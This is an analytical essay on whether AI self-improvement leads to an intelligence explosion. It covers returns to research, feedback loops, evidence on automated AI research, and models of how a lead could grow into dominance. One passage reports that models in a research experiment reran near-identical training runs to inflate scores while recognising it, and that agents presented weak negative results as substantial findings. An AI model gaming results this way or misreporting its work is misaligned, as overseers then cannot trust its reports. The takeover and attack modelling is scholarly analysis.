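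An intelligence explosion that ends at a ceiling would still have most of the consequences that people hope for or fear. If the best possible machine is as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, the ceiling makes little difference to people. It matters more for competition between machines, because the leader stops improving at the ceiling while its followers continue, so any follower that survives long enough can catch up.

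### Intelligence that changes less and less

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not expect AI to stop improving. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares it to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without becoming anything like a separate species. In a later guide to that work, they predict slow effects even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, because a new capability changes nothing until people use it, and most obstacles to using it lie outside the AI system.

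"AI as Normal Technology" divides the path from a capability to its effects into four stages. First, researchers develop a method, such as a language model. Companies then turn it into a product, such as a tool for writing code. Individuals start to use the product and gradually learn what it is good for. Finally, organisations, laws and business models change to take advantage of it.

Each stage has its own speed limit. A model that passes the bar exam may still be too unreliable for a law firm, and a lawyer's daily work differs from answering exam questions. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on a given day. Institutions can be slower still. American air traffic control relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of delaying upgrades are well known.

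Competition can also cancel out the gains. If AI lets one side in a lawsuit write twice as many motions, the other side will use AI to answer them. Both sides become more productive, but the court does not reach a better verdict.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence, because a system cannot remove these outside obstacles by improving its own design. They accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such self-improvement.

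They also doubt that a more intelligent machine could far outperform people at many tasks. Narayanan distinguishes three limits on human performance. In chess, people are limited by how much they can calculate, so a computer can far surpass them. In writing, they are limited by the task itself, and in medical research by missing knowledge. Extra computation helps much less with the last two limits, and he thinks most tasks are unlike chess.

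Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who helped to write the forecast AI 2027, objects that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are close to the best possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability depends on tools and training as well as biology, and that AI is one of those tools, so the fair comparison is with people who use AI.

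This reply works only while the person still contributes something. If a forecaster with an AI system does no better than the system alone, the comparison is between the AI and itself. The reply also depends on the person staying in charge of the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that people can keep control of AI without first solving how to give it the right values, but others who expect more capable systems would not accept this.

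A critical essay, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The economic evidence so far fits both views. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan cited the writer Derek Thompson's observation that American unemployment was below 5% and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation. Their thesis predicts this, as does any theory in which large effects come later.

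Kapoor and Narayanan point out one important exception, which is that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A hospital may need years to approve a new system and train its staff, while someone who wants to break into its computers can use the same technology on the day it appears. Falling usefulness may therefore describe the economy well but conflict poorly.

### Why a ceiling does not settle who holds power

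Whether someone could dominate depends on how high the ceiling is relative to the capability dominance requires. A low ceiling makes dominance by a superintelligent machine impossible, but people could still use the machines they have to dominate one another, just as they built large empires without AI.

A stall at human level would also leave room for the number of AI workers to grow. Suppose two countries each have 50 million skilled workers. One has enough chips to run 100 million human-level AI workers, and the other has enough for 10 million. Their total workforces are 150 million and 60 million, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. If both countries increase their chips tenfold, the totals are 1,050 million and 150 million, a ratio of 7 to 1. The leading country's advantage has almost tripled without any machine becoming more intelligent. That might be enough for dominance if the extra workers built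 weapons, but perhaps not if the weaker country had a secure nuclear deterrent.

A very high ceiling can also prevent any one power from dominating. If reaching it takes a few years and turning superiority into dominance takes longer, several powers may reach the same level before any of them can take control. Diminishing returns to intelligence also protect followers, because a leader's extra intelligence would add little to its power. But this protection fails if extra intelligence remains very useful for attack. Predicting how a ceiling would affect power therefore also requires estimating how many machines could operate at that level and how much force they could use.

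### What a ceiling would mean for people

Under a strict ceiling, people would still do the work that requires independence and judgement, and machines would remain useful tools. The dangers would come largely from expecting too much of them. Lindsay worries about governments that stumble into long wars because they trust AI to win them, about officers who lose the skills they stop practising, and about a financial crisis when investments in AI disappoint. Landgrebe and Smith think that a significant fraction of AI funding may be wasted.

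A stall near human level would offer much less protection. In Hanson's economy of copied workers, wages could fall to the cost of running a copy even if machines never surpassed the people they replaced. People would at least have a better chance of understanding such machines and checking their work than they would with a superintelligence.

If added intelligence brings diminishing returns, Narayanan expects most human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. He uses radiology to show how badly people can misjudge such changes. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. According to Narayanan, no one has identified a skill at which radiologists outperform AI that would explain this growth, so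 the job may involve more than a list of tasks.

Slow change would also give societies time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend spreading defences against misuse across society instead of relying on strict controls over a few AI companies, partly because rivals can match the best systems within months. But the obstacles that give workers time to adapt would also delay the benefits of AI. For example, a hospital that takes ten years to change its procedures would leave patients waiting for treatments that AI had already made possible.

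## How fast and how far AI can improve itself

Thorstad's argument for a slowdown does not settle whether AI can add researchers faster than the remaining problems get harder, which has to be measured. If it can, each improvement arrives sooner than the last, producing an intelligence explosion. Otherwise, automating research brings a burst of progress that gradually fades. The answer may differ between software, which AI systems can improve inside a data centre, and chips, which need laboratories and factories.

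### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three ways AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI systems do the work of the researchers and engineers at AI companies, such as finding better training methods and producing better data. In the chip technology loop, AI systems take over research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials and build and run the chip factories.

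Every loop has a delay. Training a leading model takes about three months, although developers can adjust a finished model much faster. A better chip design helps only once many of the chips have been made. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months, so making as many new chips as already exist might take a year. Building a new factory takes several years. Because of these delays, Davidson and colleagues think the takeoff of minutes, hours or days that Bostrom considered is very unlikely.

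AI will probably automate software research first, because that work happens entirely on computers and AI companies can collect data on how their own staff do it. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on knowledge that specialists pass to their apprentices. Chip production would probably come last because it needs capable robots. An intelligence explosion might therefore be driven by improvements in software alone, in software and chip technology, or in software, chip technology and chip production together.

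| Loops at work | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a model: months | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Software and chip technology | Printing new chips: many months | About 75% | About 18 orders of magnitude |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Building factories: years | About 90% | About 23 orders of magnitude |

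Effective compute is computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it. In recent years, each thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced a jump in ability like the one from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4. At that rate, there would be room for about four such jumps from software improvements alone, and seven or eight from all three feedback loops together.

The percentages are rough judgements about what happens once AI does all the work in those loops. They leave out regulation, war and the possibility that AI never becomes good enough to do it.

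### The condition for acceleration

Let R be all the research that anyone has done on AI software so far, and let E be the efficiency of that software. Suppose that, in suitable units,

E = R^r.

The exponent r is the returns to research. Each doubling of cumulative research brings r doublings of efficiency.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research accumulates twice as fast. But the next doubling of efficiency also needs more research than the last one did, by a factor of 2^(1/r). Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives the change in the time that a doubling takes:

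2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the one before, but with twice as many researchers it takes only 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research and takes 1.19 times as long. Progress therefore speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes six months.

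| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for 10 doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | Time for 40 doublings (about 12 orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12.3 years | 2,700 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | 20 years |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 4.1 years | 9.4 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years | 4.5 years |

At r = 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 55 months. The formula becomes unrealistic well before then, because the fortieth doubling would take about two days and a training run takes about three months. If every doubling took at least three months, the doublings would stop getting shorter at the seventh, and forty of them would take about eleven years instead of four and a half. Developers might go faster than this by putting several doublings' worth of improvements into one training run.

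Progress can be very fast for a while even if r is below 1. Automating research could bring a large speed-up at the start because there would suddenly be far more researchers. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, ten doublings at r = 0.8 would take about two years. People living through them might reasonably call this an explosion, even though each doubling would be slower than the last.

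Under the same formula, adding loops makes accelerating progress more likely. Effective compute is software efficiency multiplied by the computing power of the chips. If AI works on both, and delays are short, their returns to research are added together. A software loop with r = 0.8 and a chip loop with r = 0.5 would each slow down alone, but together they would speed up, like a single loop with r = 1.3.

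The chip loops may be stronger than that. Historically, doubling the inputs to hardware research has led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar, though some of those inputs were physical and AI could not supply them by thinking. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which gives r = 1. Any improvement the robots make to their own design raises r above 1, unless scarce raw materials cancel the gain.

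The model makes other simplifications. It keeps r constant, but returns must eventually fall as software approaches the best possible. It also assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, although parallel teams often duplicate work. When r is estimated from historical growth rates, duplication leaves the threshold at 1 but brings the factor closer to 1, so both acceleration and slowdown become gentler. The model also treats all research as one kind of work and assumes that researchers need only chips to run on.

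### What r might be

A common way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, used this approach and got estimates from 1 to 4. Tadepalli (2026) made the most recent calculation, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He estimates that software efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio of 1.07 when the growth rates are measured on a logarithmic scale. He also collects earlier estimates from several fields.

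| Basis of the estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the computing needed to run language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Training of language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, with adjustments for other kinds of progress | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but nearly all the ranges extend both above and below 1. At 0.45, the second doubling would take more than twice as long as the first.

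Tadepalli also objects that the simple model treats all research as one kind of work. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, AI must become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do while also becoming able to do others.

Improving efficiency alone is not enough, because the tasks that still need people limit total research. Suppose people still have to do 5% of the work. If no task can make up for another, they can at best spend all their time on that 5%, and total research rises no more than 20-fold, however many AI researchers there are. If extra work on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage in others, the limit rises to about 2,200-fold at Tadepalli's central value for how well tasks substitute. Expanding the range of tasks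 AI can do is not enough by itself either, because it spreads the same chips over more work.

Tadepalli tracks how quickly AI takes over tasks by the length of task that leading models complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates from the spread of human completion times across the test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Under his central estimates, automation is easily fast enough to sustain an explosion, and efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck.

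When he varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, 49% of the combinations produced an explosion driven by software alone. He warns that 49% is not a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose. Better data on efficiency would help most. None of the combinations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest gains did.

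The historical estimates may also be too high. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a new design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at a small scale but 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Companies have been using more computing power every year, so some of the apparent progress in software comes from larger runs. An intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips would not have those gains.

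Davidson thinks the error is small, because he guesses that companies compare new algorithms with those from a few months or a year earlier, when training runs were not much smaller. He illustrates the correction with invented figures that reduce one year's gain from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. But even that would lower r by about a quarter, from 1.2 to 0.91, for example. The best estimates of r are so close to 1 that a correction of this size could move them below it.

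### The shortage of experiments

Automated researchers also need chips for their experiments. A company with a million chips and a thousand human researchers can give each of them a thousand chips. If it replaces them with a million automated researchers, each gets less than one, because some of the chips have to run the researchers themselves. More efficient software lets researchers do more with each chip, but an algorithm that helps only at a large scale still needs a large test. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a discussion between Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, gives this shortage of chips for experiments as one of the main reasons a software explosion might stall.

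Tadepalli's model leaves out this shortage and the computing power that training uses, so his 49% figure doesn't account for an important way the explosion could fail. How much the shortage matters depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. Published estimates of how well research labour substitutes for computing power range from not at all to quite easily. If a better researcher can pick the one experiment in ten that is worth running, the same chips do ten times as much useful work. But this requires good judgement about research, which current AI systems conspicuously lack.

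### Can AI do AI research?

AI already contributes a good deal to AI research on tasks with a clear score. The AI company Prime Intellect asked models to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model, starting from 3,290. The human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models, though none of them produced a fundamentally new method. OpenAI has reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks.

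AI also makes human researchers faster. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up on this task.

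For a whole company, the best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team considered most informative.

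The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully improves itself less than a year away. But a doubled pace doesn't show that r is above 1, because AI assistance adds research effort, and progress speeds up when effort grows faster, whatever the value of r. Anthropic's computing power was also growing throughout. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration, but nobody has yet seen how research would fare with no new chips.

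Results on open-ended research are much worse. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent one invented by humans, unknown to both models, in which an AI system learns from its own mistakes. Adjusted for how much it slowed training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

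Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance made their results look better, and their records show that they recognised this would inflate the scores. A company that used such models as researchers would have to check everything they reported. Newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, did better but still did not fully match it. The difficulty therefore lay partly in carrying out ideas as well as in having them.

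Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on whole research projects. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model usage, and additional money for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

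The agents proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. They then tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work, but Kirgis and colleagues found the poor quality unambiguous.

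Both experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. But METR found a similar weakness in November 2026. When it asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

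These failures cast doubt on Tadepalli's conclusion that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. He measures capability using tasks that a skilled person can finish in a known time. An AI that can manage longer tasks may still not be able to choose a research question or recognise that an approach has failed. The Decoder reports that, according to Anthropic, people now make less than 10% of the decisions about direction in work that Claude can handle. If the rest of the work depends on those decisions, they could hold back research far out of proportion to their number.

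### Redesign, hardware and energy

Takahashi describes limits that better judgement would not remove. How easily a system can improve its own structure depends partly on how its parts fit together. A system of ten parts, each with ten possible designs, has ten billion combinations to compare if every part affects every other, but only a hundred designs to test if each part can be improved separately. Takahashi notes that nobody knows whether a system of human-level intelligence can be divided up this way. He adds that a system cannot improve faster than it can predict whether a change will help. With today's neural networks, the most reliable way to predict this is usually to train a version and test it, so improvement is again limited by the shortage of experiments.

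Hardware adds its own delays. A computer can simulate a new arrangement of familiar components faster than anyone could build it. But a simulation of a device that uses a new physical effect will generally run slower than real time, because it has to model the material in finer detail than the effect itself. Testing such a device therefore requires physical experiments, which can go no faster than the processes they measure. An AI system might redesign a circuit in an afternoon but wait months to learn whether a new material works.

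The energy limit is easier to calculate. Erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, known as the Landauer limit. It equals Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature times the natural logarithm of 2. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, that is

1.38×10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.87×10⁻²¹ joules.

Takahashi gives the same result, but some of the figures he derives from it are too high. He puts the energy of one switching event in a modern chip at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules and calls this 10,000 times the limit, when it is about 3,500 times. He also estimates that an arithmetic operation on 10-bit numbers must release about 10⁻¹⁸ joules, which is between 10 and 35 times too high. The minimum is 2.9×10⁻²⁰ joules for erasing 10 bits, or 9.5×10⁻²⁰ joules for his more realistic allowance of about 33 bits.

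The corrections strengthen his conclusion that physics allows a machine equivalent of the brain. He takes the brain to perform about 10¹⁶ operations a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation. That is roughly 10,000 times the minimum energy needed for an operation that erases 33 bits. A machine at the limit could do the same number of operations on about a thousandth of a watt. No one knows how to build such a machine, and the number of operations in a brain is very uncertain, but energy clearly would not limit machines to human level.

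Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips could improve by about six orders of magnitude before reaching the Landauer limit, but by only about two with the present kind of technology. Takahashi's figure for a single switch accounts for about three and a half of the six. The rest would presumably have to come from using fewer switches and moving less data for each useful operation. Chip production could grow by another five orders of magnitude on energy captured on Earth. Capturing all the Sun's output would add about nine more, which is consistent with the Sun emitting roughly two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth.

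The estimate for software is the least certain. It assumes that training the first AI system to match the best people will take 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, while a person learns with about 10²⁴. Closing that gap would make software five orders of magnitude more efficient, and Davidson and colleagues guess that it could go on to become seven orders more efficient than the brain. Tillman doubts an estimate of this kind that relies on a rule for balancing a model's size against its training data. As Forethought describes it, applying the rule to brains implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. If he is right and only the first five orders are available, software could still become 100,000 times as efficient, enough for one large jump in ability and most of another.

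With this much room, progress could eventually become extremely fast. Effective compute has recently doubled about every three months, and Davidson and colleagues think a doubling time of about a day is conceivable. As evidence that physical production could keep up, they cite fruit flies, whose population can double in roughly a day, with each new fly growing a new brain. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and a factory for general-purpose chips may be much harder to copy.

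### Who would gain power

Who would control the explosion depends partly on which loops drive it. If software is enough, the winner needs only the best algorithms and existing chips. The United States has most of the computing power for AI and most of the leading developers, so Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to happen there, possibly concentrating power in one country or even one company. They also warn that the leaders of the winning project might use their AI to stage a coup.

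If progress also needs better chips, the companies that supply them gain influence, and these are in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States. If it needs vastly more chips, mines, builders and power stations matter too. China and the Gulf states could become central, because they can expand industry quickly and have fewer rules to slow them down. Authoritarian governments may have a further advantage if they can make their populations save more and consume less.

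Suppliers gain this power because replacing them takes time. Suppose a leading AI company depends on ASML's machines, and the Dutch government stops their export. The company keeps its existing chips and algorithms, but its chip loop can no longer grow. Its AI systems might work out in a few weeks how to make the machines, but the company would still have to build them, build the factories that use them, and find a country willing to host both. This delay would give its rivals and its own government time to respond.

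That protection is weaker if a software explosion comes first. Davidson and colleagues sketch a "gradual" scenario, in which software and chip technology cannot sustain acceleration without new factories. Everyone in the supply chain would then have bargaining power from the start. In their "bumpy" scenario, software improves by about three orders of magnitude and then slows, and later growth depends on industry. In their "rapid" scenario, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months and produces technology that shortens the delays in making chips. By then, the leader might need few of its former suppliers, or be able to dictate terms to them.

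Factories are also hard to hide. A government can see a rival building power stations and ordering machines years before they produce anything, whereas a software explosion could take place inside existing data centres. Forethought therefore treats the software version as faster and harder to govern. The companies where it would happen hold most of the data that would show whether it had begun, such as how quickly efficiency is improving and how much research AI is doing.

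## Whether an early lead grows or shrinks

However fast AI improves, one power will dominate only if it gets well ahead of its closest rival and stays there long enough to use the advantage. Such a lead is unlikely if, as Takahashi assumes, inventions spread and imbalances of power even out. One power could then dominate only through very fast progress or luck.

When a rival stays a fixed time behind the leader, the gap in capability between them is wider the faster capability doubles. The steady spread of technology therefore keeps a leader from pulling away only while progress does not accelerate.

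Takahashi allows that a chance event, such as an unexpected discovery, might bring one agent close to a decisive strategic advantage. The others would eventually catch up, but the leader could make its advantage permanent first. He calls this a "frozen accident". A shrinking lead can therefore still produce a singleton if it shrinks slowly enough.

### Three gaps that feed one another

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, Sytsma (2026) replaces Takahashi's assumption with a model in which leads can grow or shrink. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and AI that can do any job a person can. The technology gap, x, measures how much more productive the leader's AI systems are. The deployment gap, z, measures how much more widely the leader uses AI. The hardware gap, h, measures how much more capacity the leader has to run AI.

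All three gaps are logarithms. A gap of 0 means that the two economies are equal, 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has a hundred times as much. The leader begins with a head start of 3 to 24 months, during which outside advantages widen all three gaps. Once those advantages have faded, and as long as there is enough hardware, the gaps change each year as follows:

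change in x = λx·x + β·z

change in z = λz·z + ρ·x

change in h = λh·h + μ·y

Here y is the income gap, also a logarithm. When investment responds quickly to new opportunities, y is simply x + z.

| Symbol | What it measures | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How the technology gap changes by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How the deployment gap changes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
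| λh | How the hardware gap changes by itself | about −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens its use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much higher income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

A negative λ means the gap closes if nothing else acts on it. At λx = −0.14, for example, imitation would halve the technology gap in five years. Takahashi's assumptions correspond roughly to negative values for all three λs and weak links between the gaps.

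Sytsma bases the range for λz on smartphones, which took four years to go from 10% to 50% adoption, and the range for λh on the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. There is no historical evidence for β or ρ, so Sytsma tests values from no effect to a dominant one.

### When a lead feeds itself

The model's central result is that a lead can grow even when each gap, left to itself, would close. Suppose hardware is plentiful. Better technology widens the deployment gap until the natural tendency to close balances the push from technology, which happens when z = ρx/|λz|. That much deployment adds βρx/|λz| to the technology gap each year, while imitation removes |λx|x. The technology gap therefore grows if

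βρ > λxλz.

People use the leader's AI more because it is better, and this use improves it further. Sytsma calls this loop a "development flywheel".

When hardware is scarce, the leader cannot run more AI than its chips allow. Deployment then improves the technology only as fast as the leader adds hardware, so the loop has to pass through investment. Better technology raises income, income pays for chips, and more chips allow wider use. If investment responds quickly, the gap grows when

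βμ > λx(λh + μ).

Sytsma illustrates the model with several imagined worlds. In the flywheel world, all three λs are −0.2, β and ρ are both 0.9, and μ is 0.1. In the "scaling wall" world, advantages fade quickly and the links between them are weak. The "stable gap" world lies between these two. In the "intelligence explosion" world, λx is positive, so a technology lead grows by itself. The table applies both tests to each world's parameters.

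| World | Ample hardware: βρ against λxλz | Scarce hardware: βμ against λx(λh + μ) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625: shrinks | 0.0005 against 0.06: shrinks |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225: grows | 0.01 against 0.015: shrinks |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04: grows | 0.09 against 0.02: grows |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 against −0.01: grows | 0.015 against 0.005: grows |

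The flywheel passes the first test by a factor of twenty, even though imitation is fairly fast. Gaps would double about once a year with ample hardware, and about every four and a half years with scarce hardware. The gaps are logarithms of relative capability, so each doubling squares the leader's advantage. A leader twice as capable as its rival would become four times as capable, then sixteen times.

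In the stable-gap world, only the shortage of chips keeps the leader's advantage from growing. Even with the shortage, the lead shrinks slowly. Solving the equations for scarce hardware shows that it takes about 32 years to halve in the long run, which is long enough that one of Takahashi's frozen accidents could occur.

Scarce hardware can favour the leader if it spends enough of its extra income on chips, because only the richer economy can then overcome the shortage. Suppose λx is −0.14 and λh is −0.2. At the lowest value of μ, which reflects spending on cloud computing in 2025, the lead grows only if β exceeds 9, far above the highest value Sytsma considers. At the highest value of μ, which represents mobilisation on a wartime scale, β only has to exceed 0.14. In this example, a hardware lead reinforces itself only if the leader devotes a large part of its economy to AI.

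### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with parameters drawn at random from the ranges. In about 20% of the runs, the lead eventually disappeared. Between 39% and 62% reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. To get that far ahead, the leader's income has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. In the remaining runs, the lead was growing, but after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's.

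The length of the head start made almost no difference to how many runs converged, because whether a lead grows depends on the feedback between the gaps. A longer head start only gives that feedback a larger initial lead to act on. When investment was fast, extending the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share of runs with hundredfold gaps from 46% to 62%.

Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had an intelligence explosion, which Sytsma defines as a positive λx. Of the 82 that did not, 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware. Pure flywheels were rare because growing deployment usually ran into a shortage of chips. Sytsma's shorter article, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

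These shares depend heavily on the range for λx, so they are not probabilities. λx is drawn uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, which makes it positive in about five-eighths of the runs. Given the ranges of the other parameters, a positive λx always makes the lead grow, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs diverge by construction. Roughly 78% of these runs reach a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5.5% of the other 1,500. More than half of those 1,500 converge. Someone who gave a positive λx a 10% chance, and otherwise accepted the model, would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13%.

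The upper end of that range is also questionable. Sytsma derives it from Eth and Davidson's forecasts of automated AI research. Software efficiency has recently doubled about every six months, which adds 1.4 a year to its natural logarithm. If automation made the leader's progress four times as fast, the leader would gain an extra 4.2 a year. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress counts towards the quality of the technology and that a quarter of the advantage remains after rivals imitate it, which leaves about 0.5 a year.

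But this figure is the amount the leader adds to the gap each year, whereas the model multiplies it by the gap. With a gap of 4, the leader would therefore gain 2 a year in the model instead of 0.5. The substitution understates the leader's gains while the gap is below 1 and greatly overstates them later. Faster research alone doesn't make λx positive, because the leader's extra speed also has to keep increasing as it gets further ahead, which depends partly on the returns to research.

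Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest policy, which restricts the leader's chips and supply chains and slows its research, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion but in only 12% of those with one. In the remaining explosion cases, it delayed the gap by little more than a year. Limiting the leader's access to other markets, even in the strongest form tested, prevented the gap in less than 1% of the explosion cases.

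The 12% figure depends heavily on how strong the policy is assumed to be. The strongest version lowers λx by 0.06, and only 12% of the positive values in the range are below 0.06. In most explosive runs, λx therefore stays positive and the lead keeps growing. A follower would do better if it could slow the leader's research by more than this. It would also do better by acting sooner, since strong measures taken early prevented about a quarter of the explosive cases.

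The model's constant parameters also make extreme gaps more likely. A follower that is far behind has more to copy, so it may catch up faster. Sytsma notes that allowing for this would make some gaps settle at a very large but finite size. The model has no third countries or alliances, and it measures income rather than the ability to dominate.

### How long a lead has to last

A lead that is shrinking can still be long enough for an attack. For this reason, the models by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare lengths of time. If L is the follower's lag, A the time it takes to prepare an attack and D the time it takes to prepare a defence, the leader can win if

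A < L + D.

The leader wins whenever the attack takes less time than the defence, or less time than the lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use this to set a minimum for the chance of a single power without exact figures. In their example, someone expects a lag of months, an attack that takes days, and a defence that takes about half as long as the attack. This person sees a 92% chance that events will happen in an order that guarantees the leader wins. The chance of a single power could be higher, because the leader might also win if the attack took longer than the lag or the defence alone, but less time than the two combined.

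Precise estimates can give false confidence. In the example with a 15-day lag, the 0.3% chance of a single power assumes that the lag and the attack each have a standard deviation of only 3 days. If both standard deviations were 10 days, the chance would be about 20%.

In the more elaborate models, the AI systems choose whether to attack. Suppose the leader values victory at 100 and leaving its rival alone at 50. If a failed attack is worth 0, the leader attacks whenever its chance of success is above 50%. If failure brings retaliation worth −400, the chance must be above 90%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect leaders to attack in most cases unless failure carries a substantial penalty. A follower could attack too, but it would need A + L < D, so the lag is now a disadvantage to the attacker.

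More rivals make a single dominant power less likely, because the leader has to defeat all of them. If its chance against each is 92% and the contests are independent, its chance of defeating five is 66%, and of defeating ten, 43%. Having more rivals also tends to shorten the lag between the leader and the next developer, because someone is likely to be close behind. Sudden jumps in capability would lengthen the lag, since the second developer to make the jump might do so much later.

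The lag is easier to observe than the other quantities in these models, and recent rankings give some idea of how long it is.

### The gaps in 2026

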